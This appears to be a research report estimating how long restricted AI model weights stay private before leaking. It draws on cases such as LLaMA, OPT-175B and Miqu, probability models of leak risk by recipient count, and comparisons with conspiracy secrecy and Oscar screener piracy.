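Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 405B were all due for open release when they leaked, which makes them weaker evidence than they look. Stability AI planned to keep SDXL 0.9 gated for only 26 days, from 22 June to 18 July, so any leak had to happen within that time. People may also be more careless with a file, or feel less guilty about posting it, when it will soon be public.

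LLaMA is the exception among these leaks because Meta had announced no date for opening it to the public. Access could have stayed restricted for years, but the weights leaked in the first week. Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, less than five months after announcing LLaMA, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Of these leaks, LLaMA's is the one that should worry a developer who wants to restrict access to a model indefinitely, but a single case can't show how often such restrictions fail.

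Times in the table run from the day researchers could first apply for or obtain the weights, because the exact dates of first delivery aren't public. The table omits Mistral's Miqu because its start date is unknown, so its leak can't be called fast or slow. Llama 3.1 405B also has no known start date, and is included only as an example of a leak just before launch.

| Model | Gate opened | Leak | Developer's open release | Size of files | Containment time |
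|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10 August 2022 | Probably 17 August 2022 | 22 August 2022 | 4.2 GB | About 7 days, at most 12 |
| LLaMA, four sizes | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023, possibly 2 March | None before the leak; Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023 | 235 GB | 7 days, possibly 6 or fewer |
| SDXL 0.9 | 22 June 2023 | About 5 July 2023 | 9 July 2023; version 1.0 on 26 July | 91.3 GB | About 13 days |
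| Llama 3.1 405B | Unknown | 22 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | About 820 GB | Unknown |

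## Releases that stayed contained for months or longer

Nearly ten months before LLaMA, Meta offered researchers a larger language model, OPT-175B. Hundreds of organisations got a copy, and there is no sign that anyone posted it publicly until 2023. GPT-2 stayed contained until OpenAI released it, and Mistral's Miqu may have stayed contained for almost four months.

Late leaks are harder to date than early ones because journalists and hobbyists have usually moved on to newer models. OPT-175B's leak attracted so little attention that its date is uncertain by as much as eight months.

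### OPT-175B

OPT-175B has 175 billion weights, as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could use only as a hosted service. Meta opened applications for the weights on 3 May 2022. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), academics, industrial research laboratories, and people working in government or civil society could apply. Anyone could download the smaller models in the family, which had up to 30 billion weights at launch.

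Meta also published its training code and a logbook of the training run, which outsiders could in principle have used to build a similar model. But Meta had trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, so getting a copy was far easier than building one. In an online discussion of the announcement, one programmer called a leak inevitable, and another thought that anyone with bad intentions could pay a graduate student for the file.

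#### How Meta chose the recipients

By 26 July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model, and Meta had granted access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries (Meta, 2022). They included about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories, but Meta didn't describe the other 290 or so.

Meta's staff manually checked that the information on each request form was accurate and consistent before sending a download link. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an email address that matched their institution, and described their planned research in detail. These applicants could lose their careers if Meta traced a leak to them.

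Meta's acceptance rate is unknown. Dividing 668 by 4,500 gives 15%, but several people at one university may have applied separately, and lower-priority applicants may still have been waiting in July. The number of people with access is also unknown. If each of the 668 entities shared the files among five people, more than 3,000 people could have copied them.

#### When the public copy appeared

The Hugging Face user Neko-Institute-of-Science later posted a copy that anyone could download, titled *OPT-175B-NumPy*. NumPy is a widely used format for storing arrays of numbers. The uploader wrote that they had converted the weights on their own hardware, using about 600 gigabytes of hard-disk space as a slow substitute for memory. They included Meta's licence but didn't say where they got the original files.

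An archived copy of the page from 16 October 2024 labels every file "over 1 year ago", so the upload happened before mid-October 2023. Hugging Face also uses the labels "about 1 year" and "almost 2 years", which suggests that "over 1 year" covers roughly 15 to 21 months and that the upload probably happened between mid-January and mid-July 2023.

The uploader's note recommends running the model with FlexGen, a program whose code repository dates from 15 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. This suggests the weights were posted no earlier than that, but the uploader could have added the note later. FlexGen also borrowed its file format from another program, Alpa, so someone could have had a reason to convert the weights before FlexGen existed.

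April 2023 is a reasonable guess, since Neko-Institute-of-Science (2023) was posting converted LLaMA files that month. The OPT repository's dated commit history would show the actual date.

Counting from 3 May 2022, OPT-175B stayed contained for between 288 days (if the copy appeared on 15 February 2023) and 531 days (if it appeared on 16 October 2023). That is about nine to seventeen months, and probably less than fifteen. The true start is slightly later than 3 May, because Meta had to screen the first applicants before sending them anything. But all 668 entities had access by 26 July 2022, more than six months before 15 February 2023.

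Web searches turn up no earlier public copy. Someone may have shared a little-noticed torrent that has since disappeared, so the nine-month figure is less certain than it looks from the dates behind it.

Unlike OPT, LLaMA leaked within a week, even though Meta reviewed applications for access to both models. It isn't quite certain that LLaMA leaked first, because the possible dates for the OPT copy begin nine days before Meta announced LLaMA.

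#### Whether it was a leak

Meta seems not to have opened the weights to everyone before the Hugging Face copy appeared, so the copy was probably not an ordinary repost. On 15 June 2023 a user opened an issue titled "Access request for opt-175b" in facebookresearch's public issue list. The user had filled in the form with a Nanjing University email address and had heard nothing for more than a week. Meta therefore still required people to request access near the end of the period in which the copy probably appeared, although it may have stopped paying much attention to the requests.

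The posting counts as a leak because the uploader gave the public a file that Meta was giving only to approved applicants. The uploader may have thought that attaching the licence made the posting legitimate, but the licence is less helpful for deciding the question, because Meta used the same noncommercial licence for every model in the family, including the small ones that anyone could download. Only the application form set OPT-175B apart.

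#### Why so few people noticed

In 2022 a hobbyist could do little with OPT-175B, because running it took more than 350 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Meta presented the need for "only 16" of Nvidia's V100 chips as an advance in accessibility, which it may have been for a university laboratory. But the newsletter article *GPT-Free* noted that a model of this size "takes a lot of horsepower".

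FlexGen lowered that barrier. It keeps most of the model in ordinary memory or on disk and moves pieces to the graphics chip as they are needed. In its developers' tests of OPT-175B on a machine with a single 16-gigabyte chip, two older programs produced about one token (a word or part of a word) every 100 seconds. FlexGen produced 0.69 tokens a second, or 1.12 when it also compressed the weights. Those speeds come from processing many requests together, so a single answer would have arrived much more slowly. Still, a person with one modest chip who was willing to wait could now use the model, and the public copy came in the format that FlexGen needed.

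FlexGen may have prompted the upload, since the timing and the uploader's note both fit that explanation. But both would look much the same if the uploader had wanted to preserve the model or show off a difficult conversion.

By then OPT-175B had competition. The BigScience research project had released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, in the summer of 2022, and LLaMA's smaller versions were much easier to run. The OPT copy had six likes on Hugging Face by October 2024. Anyone listing leaks from news reports would probably have recorded OPT-175B as never having leaked.

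OPT-175B is weaker evidence that gated access works than its long containment time suggests. Hundreds of organisations held the weights for at least six months without a known public posting, but most of their members had little to gain from posting a file that hardly anyone could run, and one person eventually posted it.

### Miqu

An employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers leaked the model known as Miqu. According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day.

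Mistral has not published the date when it first gave Miqu to a customer. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 and had finished pretraining, the main stage of training, on the day it released Mistral 7B. That release was on 27 September 2023, and no customer could have had the finished weights before then, so Miqu stayed contained for at most 123 days, or about four months.

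A fair guess is that Miqu's weights stayed contained for two to four months, but only the upper limit has firm evidence. The period starts when the first customer received the weights, even if the leaker's employer became a customer later. If the first delivery was in mid-January, the weights leaked within two weeks. But Mensch's statement suggests the period was longer. He called Miqu an "old model" and said Mistral had made it to start working quickly with "a few selected customers", so the company probably didn't wait until January to deliver it.

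The number of recipients is also unclear. Mensch said that Mistral had given the model to "a few" customers, which suggests a tightly controlled release, but in the same statement he said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". He may have meant that Mistral had made no secret of it, or that the customers could share it freely among their staff.

#### A compressed copy

The leaked file was a quantised version of the model, meaning each weight was stored with fewer digits. This makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality. Mensch didn't explain whether Mistral had supplied the model in that form or someone had compressed it afterwards.

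The full-precision weights may therefore never have leaked. Another user soon converted the file back to the usual format, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, called the result "a good unquantized version". This kind of conversion makes a model easier to train further, but it can't restore the precision lost in quantisation.

Containment ended when the compressed copy, Miqu, appeared, because anyone could then download a version that did nearly everything the original could, despite the missing digits. Miqu came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on the EQ-Bench benchmark. The Decoder reported that early tests by users also put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks.

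#### Working out what had leaked

For a few days, users didn't know what they had downloaded. The Hugging Face page said the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and Labonne wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral often released models with little or no announcement, which made the rumours of a deliberate leak plausible.

Without Mensch's statement, Miqu might have remained a rumour. Mistral could have refused to comment, as Meta did at first with LLaMA, and a company that sells access to its models has some reason to do so. A record that includes only leaks confirmed by the developer will miss cases where the developer stays silent.

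Mistral didn't seem to want the files removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and told followers to "stay tuned" for something better. In a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked Hugging Face to take the model down out of respect for Mistral and to avoid setting a precedent that would discourage other companies from sharing models. Others replied that they would torrent it or upload it again. Mistral probably lost little by leaving it up, since it already had newer models to sell.

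### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, starting with the smallest. Solaiman says staged releases like this are meant to leave time between steps to watch for misuse and study possible harms. OpenAI did some of that research itself and some with outside partners.

GPT-2's containment time was shorter than the nine months between OpenAI's announcement of the model in February and its release of the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. OpenAI kept the largest version to itself for the first part of that period, so that part does not count as containment time. In May, OpenAI announced that it was sharing the larger versions with research partners. In August, it said that four research organisations, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, were studying the largest one.

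The largest GPT-2 stayed contained for about six months if the first partner received the weights in May, and for less time if OpenAI announced the partnerships before delivering the weights. OpenAI then published the weights itself, with no known leak from the partners, so the case is censored.

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published a full-size reproduction of GPT-2 that they had trained. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and reported results similar to GPT-2's on standard tests. For the last two months or so that OpenAI withheld the original, anyone who wanted a large GPT-2 could use theirs, which reduced the temptation to leak OpenAI's.

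GPT-2 is modest evidence that restricting access to weights keeps them contained. The largest version would take up only about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so any of the four organisations that received it could easily have passed it on, and apparently none did. But each had agreed to study the model's risks, which made them about the safest recipients a developer could choose, so a developer with 668 recipients can't expect the same result.

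### Models with no known leak

For most gated models, the available evidence doesn't show whether the weights leaked. If a developer says a model "never leaked", that could mean somebody searched for a public copy and found none, or only that nobody has mentioned one. A search is better evidence, but proving that no copy was ever public would require a record of every file-sharing site and forum since the developer first shared the weights.

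A search for exact duplicates of the developer's files would have missed both leaks described above, because the OPT-175B copy was in a different format from Meta's files and the Miqu copy was compressed and renamed. A useful search would cover converted and compressed versions, include torrent sites and archived forum threads as well as Hugging Face, and record its date. Even then, it would help to ask people who use similar models, since Miqu's users noticed the resemblance to Mistral's models before Mistral confirmed it.

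Several models deserve a search of this kind:

- Grover, a 2019 model for writing and detecting fake news, came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied, and later published it.
- GLM-130B, Tsinghua University's language model, had an application form by August 2022.
- BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta announced in the same month, had a 175-billion-weight version that was available on request. Meta had made it by training OPT-175B further, so its recipients held a close relative of a model that did leak.
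- AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein model, has had gated weights since November 2024.

AlphaFold 3 would be the most informative case for a developer planning a gate today. Carter and Butchello still described its weights as restricted in January 2026, about fourteen months after the gate opened. If a careful search found no public copy from that period, AlphaFold 3 would be a censored case about as long as OPT-175B's entire containment, and for a model that many scientists want. But a restriction on the official download page does not show whether copies exist elsewhere. OPT-175B still had an application form around the time a stranger put its weights on Hugging Face.

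GLM-130B and BlenderBot 3 could be useful comparisons for OPT-175B. Tsinghua and Meta offered them within a few months of it, when few people could run models of that size. OPT-175B would look like an unlucky exception if both stayed contained for longer. But if someone quietly posted either of them too, large models from that period leaked more often than the press coverage suggests.

Each newer restricted release provides less evidence about how long weights stay contained. A model released under restricted access in January 2026 has had at most eleven months to leak, so it can't yet show whether weights stay contained through a second year.

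### The slow cases side by side

The table follows the same rules as the one for the fast cases. Times are counted from when gated access opened if the date of the first delivery isn't public. Miqu is included because it may have stayed contained for months, although the time could have been much shorter. Grover, GLM-130B and BlenderBot 3 are left out because too few of their dates are known. File sizes are estimates based on the number of weights, at two bytes per weight for OPT-175B and Miqu and four for GPT-2.

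| Model | Gate opened | Leak | Developer's open release | Size of files | Containment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 3 May 2022 | Probably between 15 February and mid-July 2023, at the latest mid-October 2023 | None known | About 350 GB | About 9 to 17 months, probably under 15 |
| Miqu | Unknown, but not before 27 September 2023 | About 28 January 2024 | None known | Under 140 GB, because compressed | At most 4 months |
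| GPT-2, largest version | About May 2019 | None known | 5 November 2019 | About 6 GB | About 6 months, ended by OpenAI |
| AlphaFold 3 | November 2024 | Unknown | None by January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

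## Does a leak become certain as recipients are added?

One argument against gated releases is that every recipient is another chance of a leak, so a developer that keeps approving people will eventually approve someone who posts the file. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made a version of this argument in April 2026, after outsiders reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying "It was bound to happen." Lindner thought the risk grew with every addition to "this elite group".

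Adding recipients almost certainly raises the risk of a leak, but whether a leak becomes nearly inevitable depends on how likely each recipient is to leak. With 40 recipients, the overall chance of a leak could be under 1% or about a third.

### The breach of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to fix them. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since.

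One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

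Intruders gained access to Mythos, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that participants use the model through Anthropic's service or cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. This hosted access gave the intruders no weights file to post, so Mythos doesn't belong in a record of how long weights stayed contained.

The breach also supports Lindner's argument less than it seems to. He reasoned that some 40 companies had the model and that thousands of people inside them could probably use it. (Anthropic lists 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 further organisations.) But the access reportedly came through a contractor that tested Anthropic's models, and no report names that contractor as one of the organisations Anthropic had selected. The contractor's employee could presumably have got in even if Anthropic had chosen only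 five partners.

### The formula

Suppose each recipient has the same chance, q, of leaking the weights over some fixed period, and that no recipient's behaviour affects another's. One recipient keeps the weights private with probability 1 − q. Two recipients both do so with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q), and N recipients with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks is therefore

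P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The values of q in this table are illustrations, not measurements. The 668 is the number of organisations that had OPT-175B by July 2022.

| Recipients (N) | P if q = 0.01% | P if q = 0.1% | P if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 668 | 6% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the chance of at least one leak reaches 95% when the number of recipients is about 3 divided by each recipient's chance of leaking. That is 300 recipients if each has a 1% chance of leaking, but 30,000 if each has a 0.01% chance. If every recipient becomes ten times less likely to leak, a developer can approve ten times as many for the same overall risk.

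Each new recipient also adds less to P than the one before. At q = 0.1%, the first 668 recipients raise the chance of a leak to 49%, and another 668 raise it only to 74%. Turning away one more applicant therefore does little to protect a developer that has already handed out thousands of copies, but a developer with five recipients has more reason to consider the sixth carefully.

### Adding time

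The formula gives the chance of a leak over a period but not how long containment lasts. For that, replace q with a leak rate, r, the chance per unit of time that a recipient leaks. If r is constant, one recipient has still not leaked by time t with probability e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. For N independent recipients, the chance that the weights are still contained is e^(−rNt). The mean containment time is

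1 / (rN)

If each recipient leaked a model at a rate of 0.1% per year, a figure invented for illustration, the model would stay contained for an average of 25 years with 40 recipients, 18 months with 668, and four months with 3,000. Doubling the number of recipients halves the average. Most releases would leak sooner than the average, because a few long-lasting ones pull it up. With 1,000 recipients, the average is one year, but half of releases would leak within about eight months and 63% within a year.

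N and t enter the formula only as a product, so recipient-days are a useful measure. Ten recipients who hold a model for ten years create the same risk as a hundred who hold it for one. Each recipient adds to the total from the day they get the file until they delete their copies, even if their research ends sooner.

If the leak rate is constant, the formula implies that even a single recipient will eventually leak the weights. This is of little use to a developer, because "eventually" could mean a thousand years.

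The rate may not be constant, either. People lose interest in old models, and a recipient who has kept a file private for three years may have forgotten where it is. Suppose each recipient's rate starts at 0.1% a year and halves every year. With 668 recipients, the chance of a leak would never pass 62%. Adding more recipients would still raise that limit towards 100%.

### Recipients who differ from one another

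The chance of at least one leak approaches 100% as recipients are added, provided they act independently and each one's chance of leaking stays above some fixed positive minimum. Without that minimum, the overall chance may level off below 100%. If the first recipient had a 10% chance of leaking and each later one had half the chance of the recipient before, the overall chance would stay below 20%, even with a million recipients.

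Vetting can't keep lowering each new recipient's chance of leaking the weights for long. Even an honest researcher can lose a laptop or misconfigure a server, so that chance probably has a floor. But a developer has a finite number of recipients, and if the floor is one in a million, it adds very little risk across a few hundred of them.

Later recipients could be safer or riskier than earlier ones. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview, and that each newcomer would first have to meet security requirements. Suppose a developer shared weights in the same way, and that the first 50 recipients each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, for a total risk of 5%. If the 150 newcomers were equally risky, the total risk across all 200 recipients would rise to 18%. If the security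 checks cut each newcomer's chance to 0.02%, the total would rise only to 8%. But if the developer relaxed its checks to grow quickly and each newcomer had a 0.5% chance, the total would reach 55%.

Adding recipients can also change how the existing ones behave. If only three people have a file, each knows the developer will suspect them if it leaks. Someone who is one of 3,000 recipients may feel anonymous unless the developer has marked every copy, so q may rise with N.

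#### Models that differ

Differences between models matter more than differences between the recipients of one model. Suppose half of all gated models go to careful communities, where each recipient has a 0.01% chance of leaking, and half go to careless ones, where the chance is 1%. If each model has 668 recipients, about 6% of the models in careful communities leak and nearly all of those in careless ones do, so 53% leak overall. Putting the average chance, 0.505%, into the formula would give 97%.

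The gap is even larger for a 95% risk of a leak. If every recipient had the average chance of leaking, about 600 recipients would be enough to reach that risk. When some communities are more careful than others, it takes about 23,000, because the careful ones have to start leaking too.

The formula overstates the risk here because extra recipients in a careless community make no difference once the model has leaked. If each model instead had 334 careful recipients and 334 careless ones, the risk of a leak would go back to 97%.

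A developer rarely knows in advance which sort of community it has, but it can learn from whether the model leaks. In this example, if a model with 668 recipients doesn't leak during the period, the odds are about 770 to 1 that its recipients are the careful sort. Adding more recipients of the same kind would then be fairly safe. The simple formula doesn't account for this learning, because it assumes that q is known from the start.

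### Shared weak points

Recipients often depend on the same website, cloud company or contractor. If a single break-in there would expose the weights, the risk has a part that doesn't depend on the number of recipients. Call the chance of that break-in s. Then

P = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q)^N

With s at 5% and q at 0.1%, the risk of a leak is 5.1% with one recipient and 8.7% with 40. Cutting the recipients from 40 to 20 would lower the risk to 6.9%, but keeping all 40 and removing the shared weak point would lower it further, to 3.9%.

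The Mythos breach fits this pattern better than it fits Lindner's. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". He said the intruders had needed a contractor, a pattern in the web addresses, and a guess on the first day.

The simple formula can also be too pessimistic when recipients share infrastructure. If every recipient is perfectly careful but stores the weights with the same hosting company, which has a 0.1% chance of a breach, then each recipient has a 0.1% chance of being the source of a leak. For 668 recipients, the formula gives a 49% chance of a leak. The true chance is 0.1%, because either all the copies are exposed or none are.

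### Counting people instead of organisations

With Lindner's numbers, the risk depends heavily on whether N counts companies or people. At q = 0.1%, the risk is 4% for 40 recipients and 95% for 3,000, and both counts could describe the same 40 companies. The results differ because the same q is used for a company and for a person. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking and each company has 75 people with access, each company has about a 7% chance, and the total risk is 95% whichever way N is counted.

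When individuals leak the weights, N should be the number of people who can copy the file. Miqu, for example, leaked through an employee of a customer. Limiting each organisation to five named people may therefore reduce the risk of a leak more than approving fewer organisations and letting them share the file internally.

A list of named recipients may not include the person who leaks. Film studios send awards voters advance copies of films, known as screeners, and pirates put some of them online. Nakashima (2011), in *In awards season, movie leakers are 'Enemy Within'*, reported that the person who uploads a screener is typically several steps removed from the recipient, who often doesn't know about the leak. The television show *Live! with Regis and Kelly* was the source of two film leaks in four months, which would be very unlikely if all recipients were equally risky. Its owner, Disney,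 responded by letting only a few key employees receive screeners.

### Grimes's model of how secrets fail

David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used similar mathematics to ask how long a conspiracy could stay secret. Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would need so many participants that somebody would soon have talked. The model gives each of N conspirators a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, whether on purpose or by accident. It then calculates a yearly failure rate, φ, and the chance L that the secret is out after t years:

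φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

The expression for φ is the recipient formula applied to one year. It gives the probability that at least one person leaks in that year, so it can't exceed 1. But the second equation uses φ as a rate, the expected number of leaks a year, which should keep growing as people are added. The failure rate in this model therefore levels off at one a year, and even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

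Grimes's own results show the levelling off. This table compares them with a rate that grows in proportion to N, using the same p, about four in a million.

| Supposed conspiracy | People | Years to 95%, by Grimes | Years to 95%, rate proportional to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine dangers hidden by public health bodies | 22,000 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| Faked moon landing | 411,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

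The two versions agree for smaller groups and diverge for very large ones. This doesn't weaken Grimes's conclusion, since a higher rate would only expose large conspiracies sooner. But the difference would matter a good deal for weights. Under Grimes's equations, the chance of a leak in the first week can't exceed 2%, however many people have the file, and LLaMA leaked in about a week. The ceiling exists because Grimes measured time in years. If Grimes had used months, the rate would have levelled off at one leak a month instead of one a year.

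Grimes (2016) fixed a different error that March, in *Correction*. The original paper also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, and for these groups its curves showed the chance that a secret had come out rising and then falling. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this was like dead patients coming back to life. The corrected model adds up the failure rate over time instead of using only its latest value. The formula for φ stayed the same, so the levelling off remains. Anyone adapting the model to weights should use the corrected version, because a developer's list of recipients usually changes from month to month.

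#### Where the value of p comes from

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and a scandal over the FBI's forensic tests. For each, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. For PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, the estimate was about four in a million per person per year. It was nearly the same for Tuskegee, and 60 times higher for the FBI case, with 500 people and six years.

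A commenter called mjrobbins objected in the same discussion that three cases so far apart can't support a general value. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Both points are fair, but the lowest estimate is cautious only for Grimes's purpose, which was to argue that conspiracies fail. A developer that relied on it to predict whether its weights would stay private could underestimate the risk of a leak.

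Grimes acknowledged that using only exposed secrets might make p too high, but thought the generous head counts, such as the NSA's entire staff for PRISM, more than offset this.

Grimes's numbers don't carry over to weights. With 668 recipients, his lowest value of p implies a mean containment time of about 366 years, and his highest implies about six. OPT-175B's weights stayed contained for less than 18 months. Conspirators hide their own wrongdoing and may go to prison if it comes out, while someone who leaks a model may expect thanks from strangers and only a mild reprimand. Grimes's model is still useful for its general reasoning, and for showing that p varied 60-fold among secrets that all came out.

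### Leaked Oscar screeners

An anonymous source at a screener distributor made the same argument as Lindner, but about films. "If you're sending out a movie, it will leak online," the source told the trade paper Variety (quoted in TorrentFreak, 2017). Screeners test that claim better than conspiracies do because Andy Baio, a writer who has tracked the piracy of Oscar-nominated films since the early 2000s, counts the films that didn't leak as well as those that did.

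Baio's figures appear in several reports. Screeners of 89% of nominated films leaked in 2003 and 2004, and of 33% in 2015, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*. The blog post *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* gives the figures for 2010 and 2011. The piracy news site TorrentFreak covers the later years in *Oscars Screener Leaks Drop to All-Time Low* and *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*.

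| Awards year | Nominated films whose screeners leaked |
|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 89% |
| 2007 | 29 films, the most in any year |
| 2010 | 41% by nomination day |
| 2011 | 38% by nomination day |
| 2015 | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 films by the ceremony |
| 2021 | Under 10% |
| 2022 | 3 films, a few weeks before the ceremony |

The cut-off dates differ, so small changes from one row to the next mean little, but the overall fall is much too large to come from the different dates.

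#### How many people had a copy

Studios mailed as many as 20,000 discs per film, according to Nakashima. AwardsDaily (2012) counted 5,784 voting members in the Academy, which awards the Oscars, and voters for other awards received discs too. The 2017 report gives a total of 70,000 discs a year for all films. That total would cover fewer than four films at 20,000 discs each, so either studios sent most films to far fewer people or the mailings had shrunk.

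These numbers allow a rough estimate of q. SlashFilm's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before* reports that 14 of 34 nominated films leaked in what appears to be the 2010 season, and that voters had received screeners of 30 of the 34. If all 14 leaked films were among those 30, then 47% of the films sent out leaked. That implies a chance per copy of about one in 9,000 if 5,800 copies of each film were sent, or about one in 32,000 if 20,000 were.

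Sending a film to thousands of recipients did not make a leak certain, at least over one awards season. If each copy had had a 0.1% chance of leaking, nearly every film would have leaked. The distributor's prediction that "it will leak" was nearly right in 2003 but was wrong by 2010.

Fewer recipients can't explain the decline either. For the share of leaked films to fall from 89% to 9% with no change in q, studios would have had to cut their mailing lists by about 96%. But they were still mailing tens of thousands of discs in 2017, so something had made each copy much less likely to end up online.

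#### Why the leaks became rarer

Studios marked each disc with a hidden identifier, which investigators used to trace pirated copies of *Slumdog Millionaire* and two other films, and two men were convicted. Baio thought in 2011 that watermarks and prosecutions had almost certainly contributed to the decline. This is encouraging for a developer that can mark each copy of its weights and tell recipients it has done so.

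A few pirates also mattered more than the thousands of voters. One group, Hive-CM8, was behind most of the leaks in the years before 2019. It then lost its email and website, along with the contacts it had through them, and said it was struggling to restart. By early 2024, screener leaks of this kind had stopped. Van der Sar (2024), in *Are Pirated Movie Screeners Off Limits Since the EVO Bust?*, attributed this partly to the arrest of another group, EVO, a year earlier.

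The voters may not have been the main source. TorrentFreak's founder told the BBC (*How the Oscars became high season for film piracy*) that somebody most likely copied the files on their way to voters, since outside companies ship the discs and run the online screenings. Warner Bros. sued a talent agency for allegedly letting screeners leak through its website, and Hive-CM8 had released those same films. Treating recipients as independent and equally likely to leak describes these leaks poorly, because a few well-connected groups drew on a few weak points, and the number of leaks depended on them.

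#### Better copies from elsewhere

Pirates also had less and less use for screeners. Most were standard-definition DVDs, and posting one earned little credit when a high-definition copy was already online. In 2015, 34 of the 36 nominated films had leaked in some form. In 2021, under a tenth of the nominated films leaked as screeners, but pirates had a high-quality copy of every one before the ceremony. Streaming made this easier, because a film that opens on Netflix usually reaches pirate sites the same day.

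The estimate of one in 9,000 or less is therefore probably too low for a file that people can't get any other way. If a film had already leaked from a streaming service in November, the recipients of its screener had no reason to leak it in January, so that screener is a censored case in the statistical sense. Gated weights seldom have a second official source, though another AI model may serve as a substitute.

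The leak rate for film screeners may overstate the risk for model weights in two ways. Anyone can watch a film, but many people who want a large model can't run it, so a typical screener probably tempts more people than a typical set of weights. The rate also comes from nominated films, which are more popular than the average film that studios send to voters, so it is too high for screeners as a whole. But the rate may understate the risk over time, because a screener matters for only a few months, until the film goes on sale, while a developer may need its recipients not to leak the weights for years.

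The film record has no containment times to compare with those for weights. Baio timed leaks from the day a film opened in cinemas, but the discs may have gone out weeks earlier or later. The median was 21 days in the season with 14 leaked films, up from 11 the year before.

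## How recipients, model size, commercial value and demand relate to timing

In the documented cases, models with more recipients did not leak sooner, although they should if every recipient adds a small chance of a leak. Miqu leaked even though Mistral had given it to only a few customers, while hundreds of organisations had access to OPT-175B for at least six months before anyone is known to have posted it. The timing fits better with the number of people who wanted a model and could run it at home, but there are so few cases that this could be a coincidence.

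### The cases in one table

The memory column shows roughly how much memory a computer needs to load the weights. Stability AI supplied the figures for its two models. The other figures are the number of weights multiplied by four bytes for GPT-2 and two bytes for the rest, except for Miqu, which leaked in compressed form. Collabnix's *Llama 3.1 405B, 70B, 8B with multilinguality and long context* lists 35 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model at four bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at eight, so Miqu probably needed between 35 and 70 gigabytes. The number of weights in Stable Diffusion is an estimate from its file size.

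| Model | Containment time | Recipients | Parameters | Memory to run | Commercial status | Measure of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | About 7 days, at most 12 | Just over 1,000 researchers | About 1 billion | Under 10 GB | Research licence, open release planned | Over 10,000 testers of the hosted version |
| LLaMA | 7 days, possibly 6 or fewer | Unknown | 7 to 65 billion | 13 to 130 GB | Noncommercial licence | Over 100,000 access requests by July 2023 |
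| SDXL 0.9 | About 13 days | Unknown | 6.6 billion | 8 GB or more | Research licence, open release planned | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Unknown | Unknown | 405 billion | 810 GB | Open release planned | Unknown |
| OPT-175B | About 9 to 17 months, probably under 15 | 668 entities by 26 July 2022 | 175 billion | About 350 GB | Noncommercial licence | Over 4,500 access requests in 12 weeks |
| Miqu | At most 4 months | "A few" customers | 70 billion | 35 to 70 GB | Supplied to business customers | Unknown |
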